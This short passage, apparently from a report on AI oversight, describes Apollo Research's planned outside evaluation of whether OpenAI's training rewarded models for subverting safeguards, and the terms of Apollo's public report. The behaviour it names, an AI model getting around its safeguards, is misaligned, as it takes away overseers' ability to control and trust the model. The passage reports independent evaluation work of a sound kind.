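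None of this directly measures whether training rewarded getting around the safeguards. Apollo Research, one of four outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, plans to examine that question using training data, saved versions of the models and records of interventions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the first claim Apollo will assess: "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo has promised a public report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.
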